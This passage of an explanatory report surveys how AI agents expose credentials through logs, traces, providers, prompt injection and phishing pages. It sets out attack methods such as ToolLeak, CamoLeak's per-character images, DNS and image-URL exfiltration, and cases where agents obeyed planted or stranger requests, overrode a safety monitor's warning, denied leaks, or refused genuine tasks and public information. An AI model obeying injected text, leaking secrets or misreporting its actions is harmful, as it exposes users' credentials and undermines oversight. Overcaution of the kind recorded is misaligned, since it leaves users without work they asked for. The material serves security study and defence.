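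The 71.2% rate is too high to use as an estimate for ordinary work because the researchers designed every task around one to three target credentials and ran the agents on small models with seven to nine billion parameters. The rate also doesn't show small risks accumulating. If the first agent retrieved the secret and the other three were independent and equally careless, each of the three would need a 34% chance of repeating it to produce that rate, which is already a large risk for a single agent.

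Tapwal and colleagues also tested pipelines of one to four agents, and the leak rate rose with each added agent. This fits the formula but does not confirm it. If they added the agents in the usual order, the second was the researcher, which looks things up, so the longer pipelines may have leaked more partly because they found more secrets. The formula also counts a secret repeated by any later agent, while the paper defines a leak as a secret in the final output.

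### Tool inputs and monitoring traces

An agent can also copy a secret into a tool call. If the tool belongs to another company, the input leaves the user's systems and may end up in that company's logs. El Yagoubi and colleagues ran 100 scenarios per model and found that tool inputs carried sensitive data the task did not need in 62% of scenarios with GPT-4o mini and 86% with Llama 3.3 70B, with the other three models in between. Each figure has a margin of error of roughly seven to ten percentage points, so the ranking of the models is uncertain, but even the lowest rate is high.

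Claude 3.5 Sonnet put sensitive data into tool inputs in 74% of scenarios, but sensitive data appeared in the logs in 85%. The logs were higher because they included the model's reasoning, which sometimes contained private details that the model left out of the tool call. In more than 65% of scenarios, the final answer contained no sensitive data but a tool input or a log did.

Developers often record agents in even more detail with monitoring tools, which save a trace of each model call and tool call to help them find out why a task failed or what it cost. A full trace includes exactly what the model read. It would show the password from the running example in plain text to every developer with access to the monitoring tool, even though Vault's audit log records the password only as a hash. Those developers may far outnumber the people allowed to read the password from Vault. Many tools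 can mask sensitive values before saving a trace, but someone has to turn masking on, and it has to detect the password.

### Providers, routers and the Dragos study

Unless a company runs the model itself, the provider receives every request in readable form. The provider may log requests to investigate abuse or faults. It may also keep a prompt cache, which stores the results of processing the start of a prompt so that the next request can reuse them. This saves a good deal of money in long agent sessions. The cache doesn't have to hold the text itself, but someone with access to both the cache and the model might be able to reconstruct the text.

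Some customers can get zero data retention, which means the provider does not routinely store prompts and responses after processing them. This limits how long copies of the secret last at that provider, but it does not prevent anyone from reading a request as it arrives. The arrangement also may not bind other companies that handle the request. Many customers reach models through a router, a service that forwards requests to a choice of providers, and a request may pass through several companies along the way.

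HD Moore and his team at Dragos, an industrial security company, tested what happens to secrets along these routes by sending nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained honeytokens, fake credentials that reveal a leak when someone uses them. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports three breached providers, stolen prompts and zero-retention settings that companies had ignored.

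Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, reports that the study ran from July to November 2026. The bait included passwords, host names, web addresses and keys for Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Each item was unique, so its use identified the request that had carried it. The news digest *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) explains that the AWS keys belonged to an empty account. The first of the three break-ins happened in mid-July, and none of the providers knew about the intruders until Dragos told them.

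McDaniel (2026), in *Dragos Canary Study*, reports that thieves used roughly two hundred of the AWS keys to make tens of thousands of requests to Amazon, and tried the first keys only hours after Dragos had sent the prompts. (McDaniel works for GitGuardian, which sells software for detecting leaked secrets.) In one breach, according to the digest's Chinese edition, *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), the intruders took every request that Dragos sent to the provider during several short periods. In the other two, the stolen requests included some marked for zero retention, a setting that doesn't stop an intruder from copying requests as they arrive.

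Others could read prompts without breaking in. The Chinese edition describes marketplaces that send each request to the cheapest seller, who can read the prompt by turning on logging. Some sellers, apparently individuals on home internet connections, tried to log in to the researchers' test servers. One Chinese AI lab extracted web addresses from more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for zero retention or no data collection. Some web addresses, such as password-reset links, act as credentials because they work for anyone who has them.

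The AI company MiniMax later acknowledged that its security monitoring had saved copies of web addresses from some forwarded requests, including zero-retention ones, and had automatically visited some of them. It turned the feature off on the routes it had confirmed and deleted the saved addresses. It said it had found no other disclosure of prompts or responses to third parties.

Within days, OpenRouter, the router involved, announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had dropped three providers and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, some of them as a precaution. It added that the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself.

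The study shows that outsiders take credentials from prompts and try them, which the laboratory benchmarks cannot show, but it is a poor guide to how often this happens. Outsiders tried a couple of hundred keys from nearly two million prompts, or about one in ten thousand. The true number of stolen prompts could be much higher, because a honeytoken reveals a theft only when someone uses it. On the other hand, the rate may overstate the risk to a cautious company, because the roughly 2,000 routes the team traced included obscure resellers that such a company would never choose. Dragos considers sending requests directly to the company that runs the model the least exposed option, but not a safe one, since that company can also be breached.

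Customers cannot easily check which companies have read a request. McDaniel reports that one router forwarded traffic to a marketplace it had not disclosed, and that several hundred routes ran through a system the researchers could not identify. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax models, advised users of some of these models to treat any confidential information they had sent as leaked. It told them to search their prompts and outputs for keys, passwords and private links, and to revoke any they found exposed.

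## How injected instructions make an agent reveal a secret

An outsider who wants the password `j3ffAlb3rts0n` doesn't have to break into a model provider or search anyone's logs. If the agent reads something the outsider wrote, that text can tell it to hand the password over. The attack needs three things:

1. The agent holds a secret or can fetch one.
2. The agent reads text that the attacker wrote.
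3. The agent can send information to a place where the attacker can observe it.

The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (a report on the model's tests and risks) lists only two conditions, saying that any agent that can read private data and act on the user's behalf is exposed. This version assumes that an attacker's text will reach the agent, which is reasonable if the agent reads email or the web.

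### The three conditions in the database example

Suppose an outsider files a report about missing orders on the company's public bug report page and hides an instruction in it. A developer asks the coding agent to fix the nightly job and answer the report. The agent reads the report, fetches the password from Vault to test the login, and then follows the hidden instruction by putting the password in its public answer.

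| Condition removed | One way to remove it | Where the attack stops |
|---|---|---|
| The secret | A tool tests the login and returns only "success" or "failure", and nothing else gives the agent the password | The agent may follow the instruction, but it has no password to post |
| The attacker's text | The agent reads only reports that employees wrote | The instruction never enters the context |
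| The outbound channel | The agent saves its answer as a private draft, and an employee checks it before posting | The password may reach the draft, but the outsider never sees it |

Each condition is easier to meet than it looks. Deleting the password from the context achieves little if the agent can call `read_secret` again. An internal report can contain an outsider's text if an employee pastes a customer's email into it. An agent that can only read web pages can still send data out, because each page request carries text to a server. The conditions also don't have to hold at the same time, since long-term memory can carry the password into a later session.

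The attack is possible when all three conditions are met, but it can still fail because the model may ignore the instruction or the harness may block the tool call. Removing one condition doesn't prevent every kind of harm. An agent can still leak a secret by accident, without an attacker, and its access can be misused even if the password is never exposed.

### What an exact-match definition misses

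In symbols, the definition of a leak in Evertz and colleagues is:

∃ aᵢ ∈ τₙ : s ⊆ aᵢ

The attacker can observe some element aᵢ of the transcript τₙ that contains the whole secret string s. In this threat model, the attacker can plant text in one tool's data, such as an email or a calendar entry, before the session starts, but cannot change the AI model or the system prompt.

Under this definition, a program can count leaks by checking whether a planted string appears in a message, without judging whether the information is sensitive. That judgment is difficult because it depends on who receives the information. A tax office may need a social security number that an online shop should never receive. People disagree about such cases, both with each other and with models.

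An agent can still give away a password without writing it out. None of the following contains `j3ffAlb3rts0n`, so none would count as a leak.

| Form | What the attacker sees |
|---|---|
| Encoded | `ajNmZkFsYjNydHMwbg==`, the password in Base64, a common way to rewrite data |
| Split | `j3ffAl` in one message and `b3rts0n` in the next |
| Described | "Jeff Albertson" as one word with a small j, a 3 for each e and a 0 for the o |
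| Partial | `j3ffAlb3rt` |

The encoded, split and described forms all disclose the whole password. The partial form omits three characters, which the attacker has to guess. If each character were a random letter or digit, there would be 62³ = 238,328 possibilities, compared with about 2 × 10²³ for all thirteen characters. A message that narrows N equally likely values to M reveals log₂(N/M) bits, here about 60 of 77. Since this password is a disguised name, a human attacker would probably guess the ending at once.

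Evertz and colleagues call their definition a conservative lower bound, arguing that an agent that can't protect a fixed string is unlikely to protect anything subtler. It is a lower bound as long as the attacker sees the messages they count, which depends on how the secret leaves the agent.

### Echoing and transmitting

An agent can echo a secret by including it in a reply, or transmit it by taking an action that sends it somewhere else. In a private chat, only the user sees an echoed secret, and they may be entitled to it anyway. But anyone can read a reply on a public bug report, and in a customer-service chat the user may be the attacker.

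Transmission can take several routes:

- A tool argument goes to whoever runs the tool, which may be another company.
- A web address can carry the secret as part of its text. The server receives the address when the agent requests the page and usually logs it, even if no such page exists.
- A file discloses the secret to anyone who can open it, perhaps months later.
- A commit, which is a saved change to a code repository, gives the secret to everyone who can read the repository. Deleting the line in a later commit leaves it in the history.
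- A message, such as an email, goes directly to a recipient that the attacker chose.

An agent's reply can also send a secret to an attacker without a tool call. Many chat programs load images automatically. If the reply includes the address of an image on the attacker's server, and that address contains the secret, the user's software sends the secret there when it loads the image. The user may see only a small picture.

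Users can notice an echo by reading the answer, but they'll miss a transmission unless they inspect the tool calls.

Evertz and colleagues don't distinguish between echoing a secret and transmitting it to an attacker. After the formal definition, they explain that an attack succeeds if the model's answer contains the secret. By that rule, an answer shown only to the user would count as a success even though the attacker learned nothing. Their demonstration with email and cloud storage used a stricter test, in which the agent had to email the password to the attacker.

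### Attacks on models from 2024

That demonstration used the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, connected to Google's mail and file services. The secret was a four-digit password in a stored document, and the agents emailed it to the attacker in 198 of 200 attempts. Each model failed once because it used a tool incorrectly.

The main experiment was broader and produced lower rates. Evertz and colleagues built ten agents from six models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Six agents were told about their tools in the prompt, and four used versions of the same models that their developers had trained to call tools. Every agent had email, notes, a calendar and cloud storage. The researchers added 64 ordinary entries and one secret labelled as confidential to these tools, and told the agent never to reveal the secret. They tried 20 combinations of tools, varying which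 one held the secret and which held the attacker's text, and made 100 attempts at each with 14 kinds of attack.

A plain request for the secret worked 1% to 7% of the time on most models and 39% of the time on the larger Llama 3.1. The 14 attacks multiplied these rates by between 1.3 (for the larger Llama 3.1) and 8 (for Google's Gemma 2). The comparison probably understates the attacks' effect, because every tool held the secret in the plain-request test and only one did in the attack tests.

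Larger models were often more vulnerable. On average, attacks succeeded 7.8 times as often against the larger Llama 3.1 as against the smallest model, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters. Evertz and colleagues suggest that stronger reasoning gives attackers more to exploit, and that the smallest models often seemed safe only because they struggled to use the tools needed to find and steal data.

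They also tested five defences on the four tool-trained agents. Two marked untrusted text with tags or random characters, and three tried to detect malicious input. On average, the defences cut the attacks' success rate by a factor of 1.5 to 2.7, depending on the model, but attacks on the larger Llama 3.1 still worked 24% of the time.

Two further tests compared secrets in the system prompt with secrets in a tool. The leak rate was higher with the tool, rising from 14.6% to 20.3% for the smaller Llama 3.1 and from 22.4% to 63.0% for the larger one. These results don't support Evertz and colleagues' conclusion that tools increase the risk even without an attacker. Every trial with a tool included an attack, and in the test without tools the models never revealed the secret in answer to harmless questions.

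All six models date from 2024, and none was a leading commercial model at the time, so the percentages are mostly of historical interest. The route from email to file store to outgoing message still exists for any agent with the same connections.

### ToolLeak and required fields

Attackers can get hidden text into a tool call without writing anything that reads like a command. Xie, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe one such method, ToolLeak, in *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective* and test it on the coding agents Cursor, Claude Code, Copilot, Windsurf, Cline and Trae.

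When a model calls a weather tool, it fills in the city that the user mentioned. ToolLeak exploits this behavior by offering the agent a tool with a required field for the agent's hidden instructions. The model copies those instructions from its context into the field, and the harness sends the call to the attacker who runs the tool.

Xie and colleagues attribute this to a gap between how models respond in conversation and how they fill in fields. Developers train models to refuse conversational requests for the system prompt. When a model fills in a field, however, the most likely next text is whatever the field's description calls for, and a call without a required value is invalid. The description also does not look hostile. A detector trained to recognise prompt injection classified it as harmless, and a test for unnatural wording found nothing unusual.

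The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The rival attacks used open requests for the system prompt in conversation, whereas ToolLeak used an indirect request through a tool, so either difference could account for the results. A fairer test would use the same wording in the conversation and in the tool.

Xie and colleagues list five conditions the attack needs to work. Three match the conditions for stealing the database password: a secret in the context, an attacker who influences what the model reads, and a destination the attacker can observe. The other two concern the channel: the field must have room for useful text, and nothing may remove the secret before the call goes out. A tool that accepts only "yes" or "no" can still reveal information, but only one bit per call.

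The researchers first simulated the six agents by giving five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, system prompts that had already been extracted and published. ToolLeak recovered text very close to the originals, with average similarity scores of 0.89 to 0.96, where 1 means identical in meaning, while no rival attack reached 0.70.

They then tested the real products with 25 pairings of agent and model. ToolLeak recovered the most text in 18 of them. In five pairings, four of which used GPT-5, no method recovered anything. In the other two, both with Gemini 2.5 Pro, asking in conversation worked better. The completeness scores don't show how much of the full system prompt a method recovered, because the companies keep those prompts private. Xie and colleagues instead measured each method against everything that all the methods recovered together. When only ToolLeak recovers anything,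 it scores a perfect 1.00 even if it has found a small part of the prompt.

ToolLeak extracted system prompts, not credentials, and the researchers ran it on their own copies of the agents. A password in the context could leak the same way, perhaps more easily, because database tools can legitimately require one. But a model may be less likely to reveal a password than its system prompt. To steal from someone else, the attacker would also have to get that person to connect the malicious tool. Xie and colleagues cite a survey of 67,057 MCP servers in public registries, which found little vetting and 212 servers whose maintainers' accounts an attacker could take over.

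### From a malicious tool to a command

The second half of the study tested whether a malicious tool could make the agent download and run a program. The tool's description led the agent to call it, and the tool's result contained the instruction to do so. Running the program would be worse than leaking one password, because a program on the developer's machine can usually read every credential the developer can, including those the model has never seen. A 2026 revision of the study added newer agents and models, so their results can be compared with the earlier ones. Each figure in the table comes from ten attempts with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet.

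| Agent | Sonnet 4.5, older agent version | Sonnet 4.5, newer agent version | Sonnet 4.6, newer agent version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Windsurf | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Cursor | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Claude Code | 70% | 0% | 0% |

Cursor and Claude Code had switched to showing the model only tool names at first, instead of putting full descriptions into its context. This removed most of the attack's first step, and the attack's success rate fell sharply with the same model. Cline and Windsurf had made no comparable change, but the attack also failed there after Sonnet 4.6 replaced Sonnet 4.5.

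Xie and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 resisted every attempt, even without the redesign they call the decisive defence. This contradicts their claim that agents without it are exposed whichever model they use. The results depended heavily on the model. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the attack worked every time on the newer versions of Cline, Windsurf and Trae, so a company that lets its staff choose the model can't count on the model for protection.

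An older version of Claude Code used a second model to check each command as an extra safeguard. In one case, this model correctly flagged the attacker's command as unsafe. The main model received the warning as more text to weigh against everything else it had read, including the attacker's explanation. It treated the warning as a false alarm and ran the command.

### Injection success rates for 2026 models

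Developers now publish the results of injection tests in their system cards. A single model's results can range from almost zero to more than half, depending on what the test lets the attacker do. The table shows Anthropic's figures for Claude Fable 5.1 from September 2026. The safeguards in the last column include probes, which inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them.

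| Test | Attacker's advantages | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | 1,804 attacks from public competitions, in 37 scenarios | 0.1% on one try, 1.0% within 15 tries | Not measured |
| Coding, earlier attacker | Trained on the 40 test scenarios, 200 tries at each | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | The same, with longer and more varied training | 56.87% | 12.80% |
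| Computer use | Trained on the 14 test scenarios, 200 tries at each | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Browser use | Attacks developed against an older Claude model, 10 tries in each of 110 settings | 2.64% | 0% |

Gray Swan, a security company, built its benchmark from attacks that had worked on several models, so it measures how well a model resists known attacks. In the coding tests, an automated attacker had practised on earlier Claude models in the very scenarios used for scoring. Anthropic considers this far more favourable to the attacker than real conditions, since most attackers can't rehearse against the exact system they will face, and repeated failures may give them away. Still, this stronger attacker succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios even with safeguards, which is a good reason not to rely on the benchmark's 0.1% figure.

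Many of the answers in the coding tests came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of Fable 5.1, because Anthropic's software passes requests that appear to involve hacking to the older model. Against the stronger attacker, this happened to about 64% of requests. Every successful attack was on Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that Fable 5.1 is immune, because the software didn't sort the requests at random and the attacks that reached Fable 5.1 may have been weaker.

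VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports Opus 4.8 results from Anthropic's May 2026 system card. In the browser test used then, attacks succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The September test used different settings, so the drop from 31.5% to Fable 5.1's 2.64% is not a reliable measure of progress.

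The number of attempts matters as much as the success rate. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. If every attempt had the same independent chance, attackers would have reached that level after about eight attempts. The slower rise suggests that attacks succeeded quickly in some scenarios and almost never in others, so an average can hide a few tasks that are very easy to attack. Attackers can also target many victims once each. A malicious email that works 0.1% of the time would, on average, hijack one agent in a thousand.

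On the Gray Swan benchmark, attacks succeeded within 15 tries 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from a company other than Anthropic, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others. The comparison has some flaws. Anthropic left out its own models that had been targets in recent competitions, because attackers tailor their attacks to the models they face. It tested its remaining models without added protection against injection, while other companies' public services may have had some. Comparing the companies' own reports is even harder. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 covered only attacks that OpenAI already knew, on only one kind of connection to outside services.

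Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1 on 9 November.

All these tests measure how often an agent follows a planted instruction, which may be to send out private data, delete files or make a payment. The rates therefore do not measure how likely an agent is to leak a password, which depends on whether it can get one and where it can send it.

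### Three products that sent out credentials

Researchers have also shown deployed agents leaking the kinds of credentials used in practice. In 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger found that Claude Code could leak API keys through DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. Claude Code normally asked the user before running a command, but it exempted some that seemed harmless, including commands that look up a name. An instruction hidden in a file led the agent to read an API key and look up a name containing it. The lookup reached a server that Rehberger controlled. Anthropic fixed the flaw (CVE-2025-55284) in version 1.0.4 by shortening the list of exempt commands.

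The same year, Zenity Labs demonstrated an attack on ChatGPT connected to Google Drive, one of several incidents that Evertz and colleagues cite as evidence of a real threat. The victim asked ChatGPT to summarise a document that contained a hidden instruction. ChatGPT searched the victim's files for API keys and put any it found into the address of an image, which the chat program then loaded. OpenAI already checked such addresses for safety, but Zenity got past the check by hosting the image on Microsoft's cloud storage, which the check accepted. OpenAI blocked the technique after Zenity reported it.

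GitHub had a stronger defence for images in Copilot Chat. It loaded them through its own server and accepted only addresses it had signed in advance, so an agent couldn't invent a new address containing a secret. Legit Security's CamoLeak attack got around this by preparing a signed address for each letter, digit and symbol. A hidden comment in a proposed code change told Copilot to find a secret in the victim's private repositories and spell it out as a series of invisible images. The order in which the images loaded revealed the secret one character at a time, although no single request contained it. In August 2025 GitHub stopped Copilot Chat from displaying images. Injected instructions could no longer use them to leak secrets, but Copilot could still read a hidden comment and act on it.

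## Whether a model can be relied on to keep a secret

Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub each closed a route by which credentials had left their products, but the models could still read secrets and act on a stranger's instructions. Security engineers therefore often advise treating any secret in a model's context as one that an outsider could obtain. The argument has four premises:

1. The model can reproduce anything in its context.
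2. It reads text that strangers wrote.
3. Neither instructions nor training reliably stop it from obeying that text.
4. It has some way to send information out.

If all four premises are true, an outsider could obtain the secret. It is still unclear how likely that is, and a company can set up some agents so that one of the premises is false.

### How well the premises hold

Models can easily copy secrets. Kirk and Daly (2026), in *Phishing the agent*, asked an agent to fill in an enquiry form on a mock website for a pie business. The agent wrote its entire credential store into the email field, including passwords, API keys and GitHub access tokens, although nobody had asked for them. The agent ran on a small "uncensored" model, designed to work without the usual refusals. A better model would probably decline, but it would still be able to copy the text.

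Many agents have to read text from strangers to do their tasks. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Claude Code Exploited via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026), an entry in its database of AI incidents, describes a demonstration in which Mozilla's 0DIN researchers hid instructions in code repositories that looked clean. Claude Code then ran commands that gave the attacker remote access to the developer's machine. Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, recommends isolating an agent so that its operator controls who and what can communicate with it. An operator can do this for an agent that reads only the company's own configuration files, but not for one that answers customers' emails.

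Whether the third premise is true depends on what "reliably" means. An instruction such as "do not reveal the password" makes disclosure less likely, but it is only more text in the context, and no software enforces it. The agents that Evertz and colleagues tested were told never to reveal the secret and still sent it out. Training is more effective, as the low success rates of some injection attacks on 2026 models show, but those rates are seldom zero. Kirk and Daly cite the security project OWASP, which lists many defences against prompt injection and considers it "unclear" whether a fool-proof one exists. The premise is therefore true if "reliably" means every time, but if it means nearly every time, the answer depends on the model and the attacker.

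Companies have the most control over the fourth premise. NVIDIA advises blocking an agent's network connections by default, allowing only those its task requires, and enforcing these limits with controls the agent cannot reach. An agent that repairs the nightly job may need to connect only to the database, the code repository and the model provider. Even with those limits, it could leak the password by committing it to a public repository.

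### The case for accepting a small risk

The best reply to the argument is that companies routinely accept small risks. They give passwords to employees, who also fall for fake emails. The newest models also resist injected instructions far better than those of 2024. Suppose an attack works once in a thousand attempts and an agent reads ten hostile messages a year. The chance of a leak is about 1% a year. If the secret is the password to a test database with no real data, few companies would spend much to reduce that risk. NVIDIA also points out that refusals and output filters make more work for anyone trying to manipulate an agent, which should deter some attackers.

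This reply is right for low-value secrets but weaker for a key to the payment system, partly because the company seldom knows how often attacks succeed. Anthropic's tests of a single product found success rates from 0.1% to more than 50%, depending on the attacker. An agent with a public email address might also read two thousand hostile messages a year, and even a 0.1% success rate would then produce two leaks a year on average.

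Thousands of companies run identical copies of the same model, so an attack that works on one copy will often work on the others. Employees vary more, and an email that fools one may not fool the next. Companies also have to trust employees with some passwords, but they can often let an agent use a credential through trusted software that never shows it to the model.

The reply also covers only injected commands, but false information can lead an agent to leak a secret too. In the running example, an outsider could write in the bug report that the database has moved to a new address. If the agent tests the login there, it sends `j3ffAlb3rts0n` to the outsider's server, although nobody told it to reveal anything. Resistance to injected commands may not help, because the agent has to judge whether the address is genuine.

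### CredLeakBench: phishing without injected commands

*CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) tested that judgement with fake login pages. It gave seven models synthetic passwords and personal details for 15 invented services, including banks, shops and health providers. The agents could open web pages, submit logins and other forms and, in some tests, reply to emails. Every phishing scenario had a genuine counterpart with the same service, style of request and security guidance.

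Each phishing page had one of eight warning signs:

- a misspelled domain name
- the right name with the wrong ending
- a number (an IP address) instead of a name
- look-alike characters in the name
- the service's name in front of an unrelated domain
- a page and an address that belonged to different services
- an unencrypted connection
- a certificate warning, which browsers show when they cannot confirm a site's identity.

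The researchers counted a leak when an agent submitted any of the synthetic data to such a page. They identified leaks from a log of the submissions and disregarded what the agent claimed to have done.

In the directed test, the user gave the agent an address and asked it to log in. In the inbox test, the user asked the agent to sort through emails and did not mention logging in, but one email asked for action on an account. The table also shows false refusals, the share of genuine cases in which the agent submitted no form.

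| Model | Directed: leaks | Directed: false refusals | Inbox: leaks | Inbox: false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9% | 13.7% | 1.8% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2% | 6.6% | 1.8% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6% | 0.1% | 9.4% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8% | 12.5% | 14.1% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49.9% | 9.4% | 20.3% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 44.3% |
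| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.7% | 12.8% | 41.4% | 45.3% |

(Llama's refusal and inbox figures are averages of the rates that Ahmed and colleagues give for four styles of request.)

Every model leaked less in the inbox test but refused far more. Claude Opus 4.8's leaks fell from 31.2% to 1.8%, while its refusals of genuine requests rose from 6.6% to 88.3%. This is close to the result for an agent that never logged in anywhere, which would leak nothing and refuse every genuine request.

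Balanced accuracy measures how well an agent tells phishing pages from genuine ones. It averages the share of phishing pages the agent refuses and the share of genuine pages it accepts, so an agent that always refuses scores 50%, as does one that never refuses. Opus 4.8 scored 81.1% in the directed test and 54.9% in the inbox test. Its low leak rate in the inbox test therefore came mostly from reluctance to log in at all.

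"False refusal" is a harsh term for much of this behaviour. In the inbox test, nobody had asked the agent to log in. An agent that reported the email and waited for an answer would count as refusing, though many users would want it to do that.

Sonnet 5 leaked as rarely as Opus 4.8 in the inbox test but completed three times as many genuine tasks. The old, small Llama model leaked the most when told to log in, but the much newer Qwen3.5-9B leaked almost as much, so a recent release date doesn't guarantee good judgement. The benchmark has no human comparison, so the results don't show that agents are worse than people. None of the seven models is its developer's strongest, so the results may also be a poor guide to the best agents now in use.

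### What the leak rates include

The 31.2% includes different kinds of mistakes. Ahmed and colleagues treat an unencrypted page at a service's correct address as unauthorised. In the directed test, Opus 4.8 logged in to 90.6% of these pages, which accounted for more than a third of its leaks. Sending a password this way is careless because anyone on the network route can read it, but the password still goes to the right service. Without these cases, the directed leak rate would be about 23% for Opus 4.8 and 10% for Sonnet 5.

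In half of the directed scenarios, the agents also were not told the service's official domain, which they would often know in practice. The services are fictional, so a model could not know from training that `kestrel-credit.example` was the real bank and `kestrel-credit.invalid` a fake. It could refuse or guess, and it often guessed when the user had asked it to log in. With a well-known bank, the model might recognise the right address.

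The results improved when the researchers gave agents the official domains and told them to compare the addresses before logging in. Opus 4.8's leaks fell from 46.9% with no guidance to 12.0%, and its false refusals from 18.8% to zero. GPT-5-mini's leaks fell from 71.9% to 22.4%, and its false refusals from 25.0% to 1.6%. Reducing leaks therefore doesn't always increase false refusals.

With this guidance, which covered only the domain, Sonnet 5 leaked in 12.5% of cases. Exactly 12.5% of the phishing pages had the right domain but an unencrypted connection, so it probably leaked on those pages and almost nowhere else. If so, it followed the guidance correctly. Weaker models improved less, and Llama still leaked in 71.9% of cases.

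Vaguer instructions were far less useful. When agents were told to act safely and use good judgement, GPT-5-mini's directed leak rate barely changed, at 70.3%, and Opus 4.8's rose to 53.6%. When the user expressed doubt about the link and asked the agent to check it first, GPT-5-mini's leak rate fell from 59.9% to 9.4%, but its false refusal rate rose from zero to 46.9%. In the inbox test, the five commercial models completed between 0% and 4.2% of genuine tasks when requests were cautious.

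A secrecy instruction seems to work best when it gives the model a definite test and the facts needed to apply it. But comparing two domain names takes no judgement, so a few lines of ordinary code can do it, and persuasive prompts have no effect on that code.

### Recovering from a phishing email

An agent that rejects a fake page still has to find the real one to complete the user's task. In a third test, Ahmed and colleagues put phishing emails about genuine pending tasks in the inbox and made the service's real address available elsewhere. An agent counted as recovering if it logged in at the real site and sent nothing to the fake one. Recovery rates ranged from 0% for Opus 4.8 to 27.7% for GPT-5-mini, which leaked in 10.4% of cases and neither recovered nor leaked in the remaining 61.9%.

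Opus 4.8 completed none of the tasks, but it also leaked nothing, and it flagged the problem in 722 of 768 cases. A careful human assistant might do the same before entering someone else's bank password. Sonnet 5 ignored the email in 397 cases and flagged it in 328. Both outcomes count as non-completion, but it is much better for the user to be told about a suspicious email and an unpaid bill than to hear nothing.

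Part of the difficulty was finding the right address. GPT-5-mini recovered in 38.1% of cases when the account record contained the full login address, but in 17.3% when an earlier email gave only the domain. The user's wording had a larger effect. It recovered in 54.2% of cases when the request was urgent, 25.0% when it was neutral and none when it was cautious. Some cautious requests told the agent to ask before entering sensitive information, so not logging in may have been correct.

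An agent could log in at the real site and still give data to the fake page. Qwen3.5-9B did both in 35 runs, and in 12 of those it gave data to the fake page after the genuine login.

### Reports from companies that sell security

Much of the evidence from outside the laboratory comes from companies that sell security products. They have good access to real systems, but also a reason to publicise alarming cases.

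Udinmwen (2026) reported one such case in *'I leaked secrets'*, published in November by the technology site TechRadar. During a routine code review, a coding assistant could not find its configuration file, so it read all the variables on the computer and leaked live passwords. Across ten sessions, it repeatedly read entire configuration files and exposed production passwords and HR tokens. Udinmwen blames a lack of institutional memory. A warning in one session has no effect on the next unless the harness saves it.

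TechRadar tagged the article "AI Scout", which is a product of the security company NordLayer. According to NordLayer's *Shadow AI*, AI Scout reads coding agents' session files and flags sensitive data in them. The company therefore profits from concern about this kind of incident. A password in a session file is evidence of exposure, but not of disclosure. The assistant's confession, which gave the article its headline, is weak evidence by itself. Agents in the AgentTell experiments often denied leaks that had happened, and a model's confession can be just as wrong.

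The behaviour is believable, because a missing setting is a good reason to look through configuration files. Kevin Roleke, a developer, planted realistic secrets in six software projects and recorded everything that the coding agents Codex and Claude Code sent to their model providers. When Roleke asked them to explore the code and help set it up, every agent sent at least one secret in every project on every run. Roleke calls these leaks, but they are exposures if the provider had a right to the secrets.

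Kirk and Daly work at Okta, which sells software for managing logins, and Okta's report on the pie website also advertises a product for managing AI agents. They tested several models in OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, search the web and run commands. They describe individual conversations and give no failure rates, so their tests show what can happen but not how often. The pie website test is a worst case, since few companies would run an agent on an uncensored model.

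In one of the more informative tests, the agent handed over a token for a test Gmail account as soon as Kirk and Daly asked for it, then warned that the token was no longer safe and that the user should revoke it. The model had enough information to recognise the risk, but it writes its output in order and had already disclosed the token by the time it gave the warning.

Another test assumed that an attacker had taken over the account the user used to message the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed not to put a token in the chat and displayed it on the computer's screen instead. The attacker then cleared the conversation, leaving the agent with no record of it, and got a screenshot in a new one. Each step looked harmless. This test is hard for any model because the requests came from an account it had good reason to trust.

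Kirk and Daly also report that Claude models often noticed suspicious requests. One said that it had live credentials in its context and refused to write code that would expose them. In a separate test, with a model they do not name, an agent became so wary that it refused to explain how the system stored a session token until they pointed out that the information was public. As in CredLeakBench, cautious models did not always show good judgement.

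An agent will sometimes give credentials to a stranger who simply asks for access. The newsletter tl;dr sec describes tests in which the security company Varonis gave an OpenClaw agent access to an inbox containing fake credentials. The tests used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. When an outsider requested access to a staging system, which developers use for testing, the agent forwarded cloud keys, database passwords and server login credentials.

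### Secrets that affect unrelated outputs

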